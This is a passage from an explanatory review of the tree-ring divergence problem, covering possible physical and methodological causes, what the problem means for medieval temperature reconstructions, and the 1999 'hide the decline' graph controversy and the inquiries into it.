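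The comparison was unlikely to give a clear answer, because most of the density records ended within about a decade of the first satellite readings. It also could not address the start of the divergence around 1960, because the satellite readings began nearly twenty years later. The test covered only density, so it offers no evidence that ozone loss narrowed tree rings.

### Trees that respond differently at one site

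Temperature thresholds may be one reason neighbouring trees respond to warming in opposite ways. *Recent climate warming forces contrasting growth responses of white spruce at treeline* (Wilmking, Juday and colleagues, 2004) reports that above certain temperatures some Alaskan trees grew more and others less. In its sample, temperature explained more of the variation in growth after 1950 than before, contrary to earlier findings.

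Driscoll and colleagues found a similar split at Lake Clark in southern Alaska in 2005. The area had warmed by about 2 °C since the 1940s, while annual precipitation had fallen by about 5 cm. At two sites, the trees grew more as April–July temperatures rose. The other two sites had both kinds of tree. They attributed the difference to late-summer drought that affected only trees on certain patches of ground. *Longitudinal variation of radial growth at Alaska's northern treeline* investigated drought stress in a much larger sample of 687 white spruces across the Brooks Range. Other studies also report a third kind of tree with no significant response.

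Esper and Frank warn that sorting trees by how well they match recent warming is prone to circular reasoning. Individual trees vary around the group average, so some will match the temperature record better than others by chance. Selecting those trees guarantees a group that appears to follow the warming.

Suppose all the trees at a site respond to warming in the same way, with growth rising by 0.05 index units per decade. Chance local factors make the measured trends of individual trees vary around this value with a standard deviation of 0.10. If a researcher splits the trees into a higher-trend half and a lower-trend half, the halves will average about +0.13 and −0.03 per decade. Warming then seems to help one group and harm the other, even though all the trees respond to it in the same way.

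Researchers can avoid this by sorting trees on something other than recent growth. Lange and colleagues compared pines on neighbouring plots of dry sand and wet peat. The pines grew at different rates, but their growth followed summer temperature almost equally well. This casts doubt on soil moisture as the reason for differences between neighbouring pines, but it may not apply to Alaskan spruce, because none of the pine sites had permafrost, one of the influences that Wilmking's group suspected.

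### Why the causes are hard to separate

Causes that rose together are hard to separate statistically. When a regression includes two predictors with a correlation of r, the uncertainty in each one's estimated effect is 1/√(1 − r²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. For r = 0.95, as can happen when two series both climb steadily for decades, that factor is 3.2. Sampling more trees from the same region doesn't help much, because they all experienced the same combination of changes.

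The causes also affect one another. A cloudier summer brings less light, cooler days and often more rain, while a hot summer is often dry. If a tree grows poorly in a hot summer, the temperature may have exceeded its optimum, it may have run short of water, or both.

Studies are more informative when they use situations in which the possible causes vary separately. Volcanic eruptions reduce light without decades of warming, and Lange's comparison of years spread across a century removes the shared trend. By this standard, drought has the most direct support, but mainly in parts of Alaska and the Swiss valleys, where growth began to follow rain. It is also a candidate in the southern Rocky Mountains. Reduced sunlight is the best available explanation for the decline in density across the cloudy north, because it fits both the geography and the fact that density and temperature still agree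 from year to year. The evidence for a temperature optimum comes from few sites and often can't exclude drought. Later snowmelt has support in northern Siberia, and ozone loss has very little support anywhere.

Later work gives little reason to doubt the 2007 review's view that several causes contributed, but it suggests a further test. If dimming lowered density, the gap should narrow where sunlight has recovered, even as summers keep warming, whereas it should widen if heat or drought is responsible. The gap has narrowed in the last few years at the two Yukon sites that Kunz's group studied, but two sites are too few to decide between these explanations.

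The European project described by CORDIS is collecting evidence that earlier researchers lacked. Its five monitoring stations record weather and tree growth together at short intervals, and its teams are analysing needles, roots and soil as well as wood. The project plans to use these data to model both ring width and density, then work backwards from the rings to estimate how much climate, air chemistry and ecology each contributed. Researchers can use the station data to establish how trees respond to heat, water and light today, but to apply those findings to the 1960s, they will still have to estimate how much sunlight and soil moisture the trees had then.

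## How much of the divergence comes from methods

The physical explanations assume that trees really stopped following temperature. Researchers infer this by comparing a chronology, which depends on the trees they sample and how they detrend the data, with a temperature series, which depends on the months and weather stations they choose. In 2009, Esper and Frank argued that some reports of divergence came from such choices.

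Their article is an editorial with schematic drawings, not a new analysis. It draws on their own mistakes in sampling trees and reconstructing climate. The table sorts the article's main warnings into four groups.

| Group | Choice | How it can create a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Trees | Sites where temperature doesn't clearly limit growth | Rings and temperature drift apart now and then, and the latest episode looks new |
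| Trees | Joining collections that end in different years | Few samples cover the last decades, so the average can jump or vary more |
| Detrending | Fitting curves that absorb slow changes, especially to short series | The chronology loses part of the warming |
| Calibration | Using regression | Estimates vary too little and fall short in the warmest years |
| Calibration | Fitting only the early years | The mismatch collects at the recent end |
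| Target temperature | Including months when trees don't respond | The target warms more than the weeks that trees record |
| Target temperature | Correcting early station readings | Corrections can increase the measured warming |

Calibrating on early years shifts more of the mismatch to later years without changing its total size. Suppose measured temperature rises steadily by 1 °C over a century, while the tree-ring estimates rise by only 0.5 °C. Matching the two averages over the whole century makes the estimates 0.25 °C too warm at the start and 0.25 °C too cold at the end. Matching them over the first half only makes the estimates 0.125 °C too warm at the start and 0.375 °C too cold at the end.

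In north-eastern Siberia, Esper and colleagues found that tree-ring records calibrated on 1941–1990 departed from temperature before 1920. Records from the same trees, calibrated on the years up to 1940 and detrended differently, departed from it by a similar amount after 1950. Esper's group therefore recommends calibrating on the full period or the later part. But this keeps the recent gap small even if the trees' response to temperature really did change, so early calibration is the stricter test for divergence.

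The choice of months matters because northern summers have generally warmed less than the other seasons. Adding spring or autumn months gives the target temperature series a steeper trend but may barely change its year-to-year correlation with the rings, so a researcher who checks only the correlation may not notice the effect.

Early thermometer readings add another uncertainty. For decade-long periods before 1940, corrections at the Siberian stations averaged up to 1.3 °C, ignoring whether they raised or lowered the readings. The corrections partly cancel in a regional average, but overall they increased the measured warming. They don't specifically allow for the growth of towns, which can warm the air around a thermometer. Eleven of the 13 settlements with long records grew from a combined population of about 20,000 to about 710,000.

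### A test in the Alps

In *Testing for tree-ring divergence in the European Alps* (2008), Büntgen, Frank and colleagues looked for divergence in a region with plentiful trees and good thermometer records. They gathered ring widths from 62 larch and 62 spruce sites and averaged temperatures from 13 mountain stations. They kept the sites where the correlation between growth and summer temperature was above 0.39 in 1864–1933, which left 40 larch and 24 spruce. Then they checked whether growth at these sites still followed temperature in 1934–2003.

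This design does not select trees for matching recent warming, but it makes some decline likely because a few sites will have passed the first test by luck. The average correlation with June–July temperature fell from 0.53 to 0.44 at the chosen larch sites and from 0.37 to 0.29 at the chosen spruce sites. Across all 62 sites of each species, it barely changed, from 0.34 to 0.33 for larch and from 0.20 to 0.19 for spruce. Selection therefore probably caused the decline at the chosen sites.

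The choice of detrending method made more difference. When the researchers fitted a separate 300-year spline to each sample, the ten years in which spruce growth fell furthest short of temperature all came after 1980. When they used regional curve standardization (RCS), which applies one growth curve to many trees, only three of the ten largest shortfalls came after 1980, compared with about two expected by chance.

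The coefficient of efficiency (CE) also improved. With scaled data, whichever half of the record the researchers used for calibration, CE was negative for both species after spline detrending and positive after RCS. Büntgen and colleagues conclude that the Alpine trees show no unusual late-century divergence, although the spruce data somewhat underestimate the high temperatures of the 1990s.

This result comes from the Alps, so it can't rule out a physical cause in the far north. It also covers only the years up to 2003, and *Revising Alpine summer temperatures since 881 CE* reports that wood density in Swiss larches has not followed the warming since 2010.

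### Fifteen groups with the same rings

A double-blind experiment published in 2021 measured how much researchers' choices affect results when everyone starts with the same tree-ring data. Fifteen groups received the same nine ring-width datasets, each spanning about 2,000 years, and independently estimated summer temperatures for the Northern Hemisphere. The groups used between five and nine of the datasets, and some discarded short or poorly matching samples. They used a wide range of detrending and calibration methods, and no two groups chose the same temperature series as their target.

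Of the fifteen reconstructions, three tracked the warming after 1990 very well, three ran slightly cold, and three were about 0.4 °C too cold for 1990–2000. The average of all fifteen fell below the thermometer readings after about 1990, so the groups' choices changed the size of the gap but didn't remove it overall.

A close match wasn't a reliable sign of a better method. One of the three successful groups had spliced thermometer readings into its reconstruction. That group and one other had detrended each sample separately, which probably removed some of the slow changes from earlier centuries. The three coldest reconstructions all used some form of RCS, the method that had closed the gap in the Alps.

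Part of the mismatch may come from the choice of temperature record. Most groups compared their trees with temperatures averaged over much of the hemisphere, but several of the sites lie in areas that have warmed less than that average.

### Nine new records from the Rocky Mountains

The experiment shows the combined effect of many choices, but not how much each one contributes. Kunz and colleagues (2026) changed the choices one after another. They measured maximum latewood density at nine sites between 38° and 69°N, with 93 to 113 samples per site. The trees were white spruce at the five northern sites and Engelmann spruce at the four southern ones. They deliberately included young trees, although the usual practice is to favour old ones.

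They scaled each record to temperature over 1893–1950 and tested it on 1951–2020, so that the scaling could not hide a later mismatch. To measure the long-term mismatch, they subtracted temperature from the density-based estimate, smoothed the difference over ten years and fitted a straight line to it. The residual trend is the slope of that line multiplied by 70 years. A value of −1 °C means that the estimate fell by 1 °C relative to measured temperature over the test period.

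| Version | North (°C) | South (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Hugershoff curves, April–September | −1.49 | −1.14 |
| Signal-free age-dependent splines, April–September | −0.90 | −0.38 |
| Same splines, best season for each site | −0.33 | −0.12 |
| Same splines, one composite record for the region | −0.09 | Slightly above zero |

All four versions use daily maximum temperature. In the north, the new detrending removed 0.59 °C of the residual trend, the site-specific seasons 0.57 °C and the composite 0.24 °C. Together they removed 94 percent of the original trend. In the south, detrending alone removed two-thirds of the trend. These shares depend on the order of the steps, because the choices interact.

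In the last step, besides averaging, the researchers switched to a regional temperature series and a common May–August season for the northern composite. Regional temperatures had risen more steeply in recent decades than the average of the local ones, so the new target didn't make the test easier.

Larger samples changed the residual trend only slightly. Kunz's group also built records from only the oldest trees at each site, with as many samples as Briffa's group had used in 1998. With Hugershoff curves and April–September mean temperature, using all the trees instead weakened the 1984–2020 trend from −0.97 to −0.86 °C in the north but strengthened it from −0.66 to −0.74 °C in the south.

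The choice of site may matter more. Over 1951–1983, the smoothed error was 0.66 °C for the nearest northern sites from the 1998 network and 0.32 °C for the new ones. Four of the five new northern sites are 221 to 822 m higher than their older counterparts. Kunz's group estimates that the older sites are therefore 1–5 °C warmer, so cold would limit growth there less. However, the northern pairs are 144 to 652 km apart, according to the group's supplement, so local weather and soil could also explain the difference in error.

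### Why the season and the time of day matter

Briffa's group used an April–September window for the whole hemisphere because its earlier work had found that density responded to both early and late summer. This window is too long for some of the Rocky Mountain sites. At Mancha Creek, the northernmost site, April averages −18 °C, which is too cold for a tree to form wood.

Kunz and colleagues looked for the months whose year-to-year temperature changes best matched the changes in density. These were May–August at the three northernmost sites and at Baker Lake in Montana, July–August at three sites in between, and August alone at the two southernmost. Correlations with these months ranged from 0.64 to 0.76, compared with 0.40 to 0.67 for April–September.

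Some of the improvement may reflect a real change in the trees. Kunz's group found that the northern trees responded less to spring and early summer in 1957–2020 than in 1894–1957, while their response to July and August held steady or strengthened. The April–September window therefore suited them better before the divergence than after it. Switching to the later months closes the gap partly by leaving out the months to which the trees have become less sensitive.

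Daily maximum temperature, usually an afternoon reading, fits better than the daily mean because the mean also includes the cool of the night. Trees photosynthesise in daylight, and clear skies tend to bring strong sunshine and high afternoon temperatures, so maximum temperature may partly reflect light as well as warmth. Kunz's group calls this explanation speculative, although cloud records from the region are consistent with it. Using the maximum reduced the smoothed error modestly, from 0.72 to 0.70 °C in the north and from 0.81 to 0.74 °C in the south.

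The difference was clearer in the Yukon study by Kunz and colleagues (2025). At its two sites, density correlated at 0.69 and 0.70 with maximum temperature, 0.62 and 0.66 with the mean, and 0.50 and 0.49 with the nightly minimum. Minimum temperatures there rose throughout the twentieth century, while maximum temperatures stayed fairly level until the 1970s and then climbed sharply. The mean therefore includes earlier nighttime warming that the wood doesn't show.

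Comparing wood density with afternoon temperatures can hide a physical cause of the divergence. If air pollution dimmed the sun, it probably lowered both, so the comparison would understate the effect of dimming on the trees.

### Drought in the southern Rockies

In the south, the new methods closed most of the long-term gap but didn't fully restore the year-to-year agreement. Correlations with April–September temperatures in 31-year windows temporarily lost statistical significance towards the end of the twentieth century. Using a separate season for each site kept the average correlation significant throughout. But when Kunz and colleagues merged the four sites into a composite, the correlation weakened from the 1960s and was not significant in the 1980s and 1990s. The decline was similar across months, so a shift in which months the trees respond to can't explain it.

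Kunz's group links the loss to drought. Density fell well below the level expected from temperature during dry periods around 1960, in the 1980s and in the 2000s. The shortfall followed a soil-moisture index much more closely in 1961–2020 than in 1901–1960. Starting in the 1970s, the same trees also grew wider rings when more moisture was available. The Dust Bowl drought of the 1930s seems to have affected the trees less, so dry soil alone may not have been enough to cause the loss.

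The southern composite shows that a residual trend near zero can be misleading. Without year-to-year agreement as well, the match in slope is weak evidence that temperature still controls the wood's density.

### Closer checks in the Yukon and Alaska

The 2025 Yukon study isn't independent confirmation, because its two sites, North Klondike River and Canyon Lake, are also among the five northern sites of the Rocky Mountain study. Kunz and colleagues scaled the records on 1901–1960 and tried five detrending methods, which gave similar results. Signal-free age-dependent splines did best, but the estimates still fell short of the measured warming.

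The later study found a large effect of detrending, but its improvement came from abandoning Hugershoff curves, which the Yukon comparison didn't include. The choice among the alternatives mattered much less, at least at these two sites.

The source of the temperature data mattered too. The Yukon has few stations, so researchers use gridded datasets, which estimate local temperature from sometimes distant stations. Two common datasets, from Berkeley Earth and the Climatic Research Unit, differed by more than 0.5 °C in several years after 1990. At Canyon Lake, the Climatic Research Unit data showed less recent warming, and using them made the residual trend positive. But their yearly correlation with density was lower, at 0.64 against 0.70, so a researcher who looked only at the long-term gap would have preferred the dataset that matched the trees less well from year to year.

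A single year can also create the appearance of a lasting change, because it affects 31 successive windows of a 31-year running correlation. At Canyon Lake, March–July 1958 was the driest in 96 years of usable records, and the summer temperature estimated from density was 2.73 °C lower than the measured one. Without 1958, the correlation was stable or even rose through the twentieth century.

At North Klondike River, frost in August 1959 ended the growing season early and left a ring more than four standard deviations below average. The Berkeley Earth dataset seems to give more weight to nearby Dawson, which recorded the cold. The other dataset draws more on distant stations that did not record it, and its May–August average for that year is 0.6 °C higher than Berkeley Earth's.

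Laboratory measurement can also affect slow trends. Edwards, Anchukaitis and colleagues, in *Resolution and Frequency-Dependent Climate Signals in an Arctic Tree-Ring Temperature Reconstruction* (2025), measured nearly 15 million wood cells from 57 white spruces at the Firth River in Alaska. They calculated the highest density in each ring using bands of several widths, including 10 micrometres, about the width of one cell, and 80 micrometres, which is typical of conventional methods. In 96 percent of the rings, the latewood was less than 80 micrometres wide, so the wider band also included paler wood from earlier in the season. This makes narrow rings look less dense than they are. If rings become narrower over several decades, measured density can therefore fall even when summer temperature does not change.

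The fine measurements had a correlation of 0.81 with mid-July to mid-August temperatures in 1950–2021. When Edwards and colleagues filtered out changes faster than about 20 years, the match stayed close for the fine measurements but weakened sharply for the coarse ones. With only 72 years of data, neither filtered correlation was statistically significant. The fine series also passed a forward test, predicting 1986–2021 temperatures with a CE of 0.31 after calibration on 1950–1985. Because calibration began in 1950, this test can't show whether the trees' response had changed since the early twentieth century.

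### Did researchers pick the methods that closed the gap?

One objection to the Rocky Mountain result is that it may be circular. If researchers try several methods and keep those whose results best match the thermometer records, a good match no longer shows that the trees followed temperature.

Suppose, for example, that the true residual trend is −0.5 °C, and that four reasonable methods each estimate it with an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C. The average of the four estimates will be close to −0.5 °C. A researcher who always reports the estimate nearest to zero will get about −0.2 °C on average, even though no method is biased.

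Kunz and colleagues reply that they chose the seasons by correlating first differences (year-to-year changes) in temperature and density, so steady warming had no effect on the correlations. They couldn't have picked a season because its warming matched the trend in density, yet the seasons with the best year-to-year match also had less long-term divergence. This is a good argument for the choice of seasons, which removed more than a third of the northern residual trend.

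It leaves several other choices open:

- **Test years.** The researchers chose the seasons using 1894–2020, which includes all 70 years of the test period. Since the northern trees' response to spring was stronger in the early decades, a choice based only on data up to 1950 might have favoured a longer season and left a larger gap.
- **Detrending.** First differences can't help with this choice, because detrending methods differ mainly in their slow trends. The 2025 study had already identified signal-free age-dependent splines as the best fit at two of the nine sites.
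- **Temperature measure.** The group preferred maximum temperature because it matched density better over years that included the test period.
- **Composites.** Nothing in the reply explains why a regional record should be the final version, and merging the sites helped yearly agreement in the north but harmed it in the south.

Detrending is the most serious of these because it had the largest effect in both regions. Esper and colleagues, all three of whom also worked on the Rocky Mountain study, warned in April 2026 that choosing a detrending method by its fit to thermometer readings makes a record less independent and overfits the calibration. Their density data from the Harz mountains show how much the choice of method can matter. The table gives the difference between the smoothed estimate and measured temperature in 2020, after scaling on 1870–1950.

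| Detrending of the Harz data | Error in 2020 (°C) |
|---|---|
| Hugershoff curves | −1.38 |
| Signal-free splines, rising curves allowed | −1.14 |
| Negative exponential curves, rising curves not allowed | −0.68 |
| RCS on trimmed samples | −0.52 |
| Signal-free splines, rising curves not allowed | +0.60 |

Changing one setting in the signal-free program shifted the result by 1.74 °C, from far too cold to too warm. The Rocky Mountain study used a setting similar to the one that overshot in the Harz. Kunz's group found no unnatural increase in the size of recent fluctuations compared with earlier ones, and a version without the signal-free step gave intermediate results. These checks make a large overshoot less likely, but they don't establish the correct slope.

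The case against Hugershoff curves doesn't depend on the Rocky Mountain thermometers, because a curve that can follow a slow rise in density will remove some of the warming. The case for the new method is weaker, because Melvin and Briffa, who developed the signal-free approach, showed that it can't determine a chronology's overall slope. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the original detrending exaggerated the gap in the Rocky Mountains, but not that the true gap is almost zero.

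### How much this says about Siberia

In 1998, Briffa's group found a smaller gap in western North America than in Siberia. Wilson, Anchukaitis and colleagues, in *Improved dendroclimatic calibration using blue intensity in the southern Yukon*, describe the problem in the north-west of the continent as an unstable temperature signal in ring width, with minimal evidence of divergence in density. A method that closes the gap in this region might not close a larger one elsewhere.

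The forests differ too. All nine Rocky Mountain sites have spruce, while 60 of the 78 Siberian sites that Esper and colleagues studied have larch. Parts of Siberia also had heavy industrial pollution, and the region has few long thermometer records that researchers can use to choose a season or check a result.

The warning about detrending also applies to Siberia, because Briffa's group used Hugershoff curves on the trees there too. Esper's group found no widespread divergence in Siberia after using RCS and calibrating on later years. In western Siberia, the group extended seven density and eight ring-width records to 2000, and both measures continued to follow summer temperature. It had no such update for the east. In the north-east, density had only a weak link with temperature and ring width almost none, so those trees can't settle the question.

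Methods also don't easily explain the geography of the decline. Stine and Huybers found that density fell more in cloudy regions than in clear ones, and it isn't obvious why an error in curve fitting would follow cloud cover. Poor detrending and weaker sunlight could both have contributed to the Siberian gap.

A fairer test would be to fix the whole Rocky Mountain procedure in advance, including the program settings and the rule for using data up to 1950 to choose a season, and apply it unchanged to other forests. The European project that paid for the Rocky Mountain fieldwork has sampled many other forests, so the laboratory already has much of the wood needed for this test.

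## What the divergence means for estimates of past temperature

The divergence could distort estimates of medieval temperature in either direction. If researchers calibrate on years when the rings did not reflect the warming, earlier warm periods will look warmer than they were. But if the rings also did not reflect the full warmth of medieval summers, estimates for those periods will be too low.

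### Calibrating on the diverging years

Suppose wood density once rose by 1 unit for each extra 1 °C of summer warmth, but a calibration that includes recent decades gives only 0.7 units per degree. Medieval wood with a density 0.7 units above average formed in summers 0.7 °C warmer than average. A researcher using this calibration divides 0.7 by 0.7 and estimates that those summers were 1.0 °C warmer than average.

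This calculation applies to inverted regression, which fits density to temperature and then solves for temperature. The other formulas change the slope less or not at all. All the formulas shift the baseline, because calibration matches the average ring value to the average temperature of the same years. If some of those years were warm and the rings don't show it, the researcher matches an ordinary ring to a temperature that is too high.

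An invented example shows the size of both effects. Summer temperatures vary from year to year with a standard deviation of 0.6 °C, and density follows this variation exactly, at 1 unit per degree. Summers are also 0.8 °C warmer on average in 1961–2000 than in 1901–1960, but density doesn't reflect this extra warmth. The table shows the temperature each formula gives for a medieval density 0.7 units above the 1901–1960 average. The correct answer is 0.70 °C, which any of the formulas would give if calibrated on 1901–1960 alone.

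| Formula, calibrated on 1901–2000 | Degrees per unit of density | Effect of the shifted baseline | Medieval estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted regression | 1.43 °C | +0.32 °C | 1.32 °C |
| Scaling | 1.19 °C | +0.32 °C | 1.16 °C |
| Direct regression | 1.00 °C | +0.32 °C | 1.02 °C |

The medieval period was 0.1 °C cooler than 1961–2000, yet all three estimates make it warmer.

If density had instead fallen by 0.4 units after 1960 while temperature rose, direct regression would assign only 0.71 °C to each unit, and the medieval estimate would be 0.93 °C. That is still too warm, but the same calibration would underestimate any period more than 1.5 °C above the 1901–1960 average. For real records, D'Arrigo and colleagues warn that including the diverging years can exaggerate past temperatures and make recent warming look less unusual.

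Researchers therefore need to check the baseline as well as the slope for shifts. Visser, Büntgen and colleagues (2010), in *Detecting instabilities in tree-ring proxy calibration*, let both vary over time. For wood density at Canada's Coppermine River, the response to temperature fell from about 0.90 in 1933 to 0.50 in 2003 on a standardised scale. For ring width at the Thelon River, the response stayed at 0.47 while the baseline dropped throughout the record. Visser and colleagues say that other studies never explicitly discuss whether the baseline is stable.

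### Leaving out or correcting the recent years

The simplest response is to end the calibration before the divergence begins. D'Arrigo and colleagues describe studies that ended calibration in 1970 for larches on Siberia's Taymyr Peninsula and in 1961 for cypresses in central Japan. For wood density on Alaska's Seward Peninsula, researchers calibrated only on data from 1909–1950.

In the invented case, ending the calibration at 1960 removes the whole error. With real data, it also excludes the warmest years, so a medieval summer as warm as those of the 1990s may fall outside the temperature range over which anyone has tested the relation between tree growth and temperature.

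Visser and colleagues argue that this approach is valid only if the cause of the divergence is recent. Heat and drought, unlike industrial pollution, could also have affected medieval trees. They cite Loehle's argument that divergence means temperatures have already reached the range where growth no longer rises in proportion to warmth. Such a record would be a poor guide to earlier warm periods, whichever years researchers use for calibration.

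In their own analysis of Alpine larches, the relation between ring width and temperature was unstable over 1864–2003 but stable over 1864–1950. Because they couldn't identify a recent cause for the change, they don't think calibrating on the shorter period is enough to make the record acceptable.

Another option is to correct the recent data. Osborn and colleagues, who mapped the density decline, temporarily removed the decline from their data, calibrated on the adjusted series, and applied that calibration to the original measurements. This lets researchers use the recent years without the bias. But the size of the correction comes from the thermometer readings, so a good match with those readings in the corrected years is not evidence that the trees followed temperature.

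### Using only sites that did not diverge

Wilson and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by building a Northern Hemisphere record for 1750–2000 from 15 regional series that still followed local temperature. Each series needed a correlation above 0.40 with local temperature, and its errors had to show no significant autocorrelation, which a lasting drift between rings and thermometers would produce. The second rule excluded a record from Hokkaido, Japan, that matched yearly temperature changes but not the trend.

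The combined record still showed slower warming than the thermometer data. In the version that D'Arrigo and colleagues reported before publication, it rose by 0.18 °C per decade over 1970–2000, against 0.32 °C in the thermometer data. The published comparison covers 1970–1995 instead, and the record rose by 0.22 °C per decade against 0.29 °C, or 76 percent of the measured warming. Earlier reconstructions that used regional curve standardization (RCS) had captured about 71 percent over 1970–1992, so the strict selection seems to have helped only a little, although the periods differ.

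Much of the remaining gap may be unrelated to the trees. Wilson and colleagues repeated the analysis with thermometer data from the same 15 regions and found a trend of 0.19 °C per decade for 1970–2000, compared with 0.32 °C for the hemisphere. Even a perfect proxy in each region would therefore have underestimated the hemisphere's recent warming, because 15 regions are too few to represent it.

The gap closes when tree rings are used to reconstruct the average daily maximum temperature in summer. The tree-ring record then rises by 0.23 °C per decade over 1970–2000, slightly more than the measured 0.21 °C. Trees may well respond mainly to daytime warmth, but the record's yearly values correlated better with summer minimum temperatures (0.63) than with summer maximum temperatures (0.53), even though it clearly missed the recent rise in the minimums.

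Selecting sites because their tree rings match recent temperatures can make earlier temperatures look too flat. If a researcher generated thousands of random series and kept those that happened to rise after 1900, their average would rise in the twentieth century and stay nearly level before it. Real tree rings contain a temperature signal, but part of the match at the selected sites is still due to chance, and that part doesn't carry over to earlier centuries. This bias would understate medieval warmth, whereas calibrating on years when rings and temperatures diverge usually overstates it.

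The new record gives some independent support to older ones. It shares no data with them, yet it correlates with four earlier versions at between 0.75 and 0.79 for 1750–1992. However, it starts far too late to test medieval temperatures, and only six of its 15 series reach 1999.

### Using other proxies

Ice cores, corals and sediments don't depend on tree growth, but there are few good substitutes for tree rings. Anchukaitis and Smerdon note that most coral records cover only recent centuries, and that researchers can't calibrate many sediment records directly against thermometer readings because their layers are too coarse or their dates too uncertain. Few of the roughly annual records in the PAGES 2k collection begin before the year 800.

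Combining different proxies also mixes records of different seasons. Depending on the century, 53 to 73 percent of the annual records in that collection mainly reflect northern summers or growing seasons. On northern land, the correlation between summer and annual temperatures is below 0.5, so estimates based on summer proxies may be wrong about changes in the annual average.

Mixed reconstructions do not avoid the problems of tree rings, because they usually include tree-ring data. Readers can check whether the other evidence agrees with the tree rings only if researchers also publish a version without them.

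### Whether trees missed medieval warmth

Researchers can compare trees that diverged with trees that didn't to assess whether northern trees also failed to reflect warmth around the year 1000, before there were thermometers. In *Extra-tropical Northern Hemisphere land temperature variability over the past 1000 years*, Cook, Esper and D'Arrigo (2004) divided 14 long ring-width records into eight from northern sites (55–70°N) and six from southern sites (30–55°N).

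After 1950 the northern average fell clearly below the southern one. If the northern trees had responded to medieval warmth in the same way, a similar gap should appear in the medieval period. The researchers found no earlier gap like it, and suggested that the loss of sensitivity was unique to the twentieth century and had a human cause. But they wrote that whether a similar loss occurred earlier "is unknown with any certainty".

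The comparison is less reliable for the medieval period, where it matters most. The regional averages agree well from 1200 to 1950, but the warmest medieval interval in these records is 960–1050, when only six to ten of the 14 sites have data. Cook and colleagues also split the trees into two groups by the shape of their age trend. The correlation between the groups was 0.52 after 1200 but only 0.08 before. They attribute the low early correlation to small samples, although climate may also have varied more from region to region then.

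One test of whether the medieval warmth in the combined series came from only a handful of trees was to delete every part of a record with fewer than five measurements per year. The series for 831–1381 hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.93 between the two versions, so the warmth doesn't depend on the most thinly sampled parts of the records. But this test can't show whether the trees recorded the full magnitude of the warmth.

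A loss of sensitivity that affected northern and southern trees alike would also leave no gap between them. The modern gap may be exaggerated too. D'Arrigo and colleagues point out that rising carbon dioxide may have boosted growth at some southern sites, though the evidence is very uncertain. The southern group also includes the Mongolian pines at Sol Dav, which responded strongly to recent warming.

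The reliability of medieval temperature estimates depends on what caused the divergence. If the cause is weaker sunlight, pollution or detrending errors at the modern end of the record, the north-south comparison fits the expected pattern and medieval estimates are fairly reliable. If the cause is heat or drought, the absence of a medieval gap could mean that medieval summers never became warm or dry enough to produce one, or that the early data are too poor to show it.

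Cook and colleagues estimated that temperatures by 2000 exceeded the warmest medieval interval by about 0.3 °C, but the medieval figure comes from tree rings and the modern one from thermometers. The reconstruction from the same rings shows most of the twentieth century at about the medieval level and underestimates the measured warming after about 1982. The 0.3 °C margin is reliable only if the trees responded normally to temperature around the year 1000.

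In 2006 the National Research Council said that the divergence reduces confidence that the relation between these proxies and temperature has stayed constant. Until researchers understood the problem better, the council treated it as unique to the twentieth century and to areas north of 55°N, citing Cook and colleagues. It had high confidence that the late twentieth century was warmer than any comparable period since 1600, but less confidence for 900–1600 and very little for the centuries before 900.

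Further warming has since reduced doubt about the modern side of the comparison. *AR6 WGI Chapter 02*, part of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2021 assessment, reports that average global surface temperature in 2011–2020 was 1.09 °C above 1850–1900, up from 0.85 °C for 1995–2014. For a medieval period to have been equally warm, trees and other proxies would have to have underestimated its warmth by more than such a claim required in 2004.

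The 2021 assessment concluded that global temperature has risen faster since 1970 than in any other 50-year period for at least 2,000 years. Its summary showed a single reconstruction of past temperature, although the two previous assessments had each compared at least ten. Anchukaitis and Smerdon criticise this because it hides differences between reconstructions. Esper, Smerdon and colleagues (2024), in *The IPCC's reductive Common Era temperature history*, likewise say that the assessment didn't adequately describe the uncertainties. Anchukaitis and Smerdon nevertheless find that nearly all reconstructions show recent decades as warmer than any other period in the past thousand years. The reconstructions differ mainly in how warm they show the medieval period to be.

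### The 1999 graph and "hide the decline"

In 1999 the World Meteorological Organization, the United Nations weather agency, put a graph of temperatures over the past thousand years on the cover of its annual climate statement. The graph had three smooth curves, all rising steeply at the end. One used wood density data from Briffa's group. Phil Jones of the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia prepared the graph. He dropped that group's tree-ring values after 1960 and continued the curve with thermometer readings. He also added thermometer readings to the other two curves from 1981 onwards. Neither the graph nor its caption explained this.

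In an email that November, Jones told colleagues that he had used a "trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was the fall in wood density during years when thermometers showed warming. The email became public in November 2009, when someone released more than 1,000 emails and other documents taken from the university's server, and many commentators took the decline to mean a fall in global temperature.

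Three British inquiries examined the matter in 2010:

- **House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, March.** It accepted that "trick" meant a neat method and found no attempt to mislead, partly because the researchers had published papers on the divergence.
- **A scientific panel chaired by Lord Oxburgh, April.** It found no deliberate malpractice. It noted that the unit's papers repeatedly discussed the mismatch, but regretted that the IPCC and others had sometimes failed to highlight it.
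- **The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review, led by Muir Russell, July.** It found the 1999 graph misleading. It didn't object to cutting off a series or joining it to thermometer data, but said the researchers should have made both steps plain.

The research papers disclosed much more than the graph. Briffa's group described the loss of sensitivity in *Nature* in 1998. Briffa (2000), in *Annual climate variability in the Holocene*, warned in the abstract that human activities may be affecting tree growth, which makes it harder to isolate the climate signal.

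The omission still mattered because readers needed the missing data to judge the medieval part of the graph. Those data showed that the trees had not registered the full warmth of recent decades. Without them, someone who saw the density curve rise with the thermometer readings until 1999 would reasonably conclude that the trees could register warmth of that size.

### What newer reconstructions show

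Recent work suggests that some of the apparent medieval warmth came from the way laboratories measured wood density. Björklund, Seftigen and colleagues (2023), in *Fennoscandian tree-ring anatomy shows a warmer modern than medieval climate*, measured individual wood cells in 188 living and dead Scots pines from Sweden and Finland to build a record covering 850–2019. The table shows how much of the variation in summer temperature this record and an X-ray density record from the same region each explain. Summer means May–August for the cell record and June–August for the X-ray record.

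| Period | Cell measurements | X-ray density |
|---|---|---|
| 1850–1899 | 81% | 63% |
| 1900–1959 | 73% | 66% |
| 1960 onwards | 74% | 57% |
| All years | 77% | 63% |

The cell record continues to follow temperature closely after 1960, including the recent warming. It also changes little when researchers skip detrending, which removes a major source of doubt about long-term changes. It shows moderately warm medieval summers and substantially warmer recent ones, whereas the X-ray record shows exceptional warmth from 850 to 1100 and only above-average warmth today.

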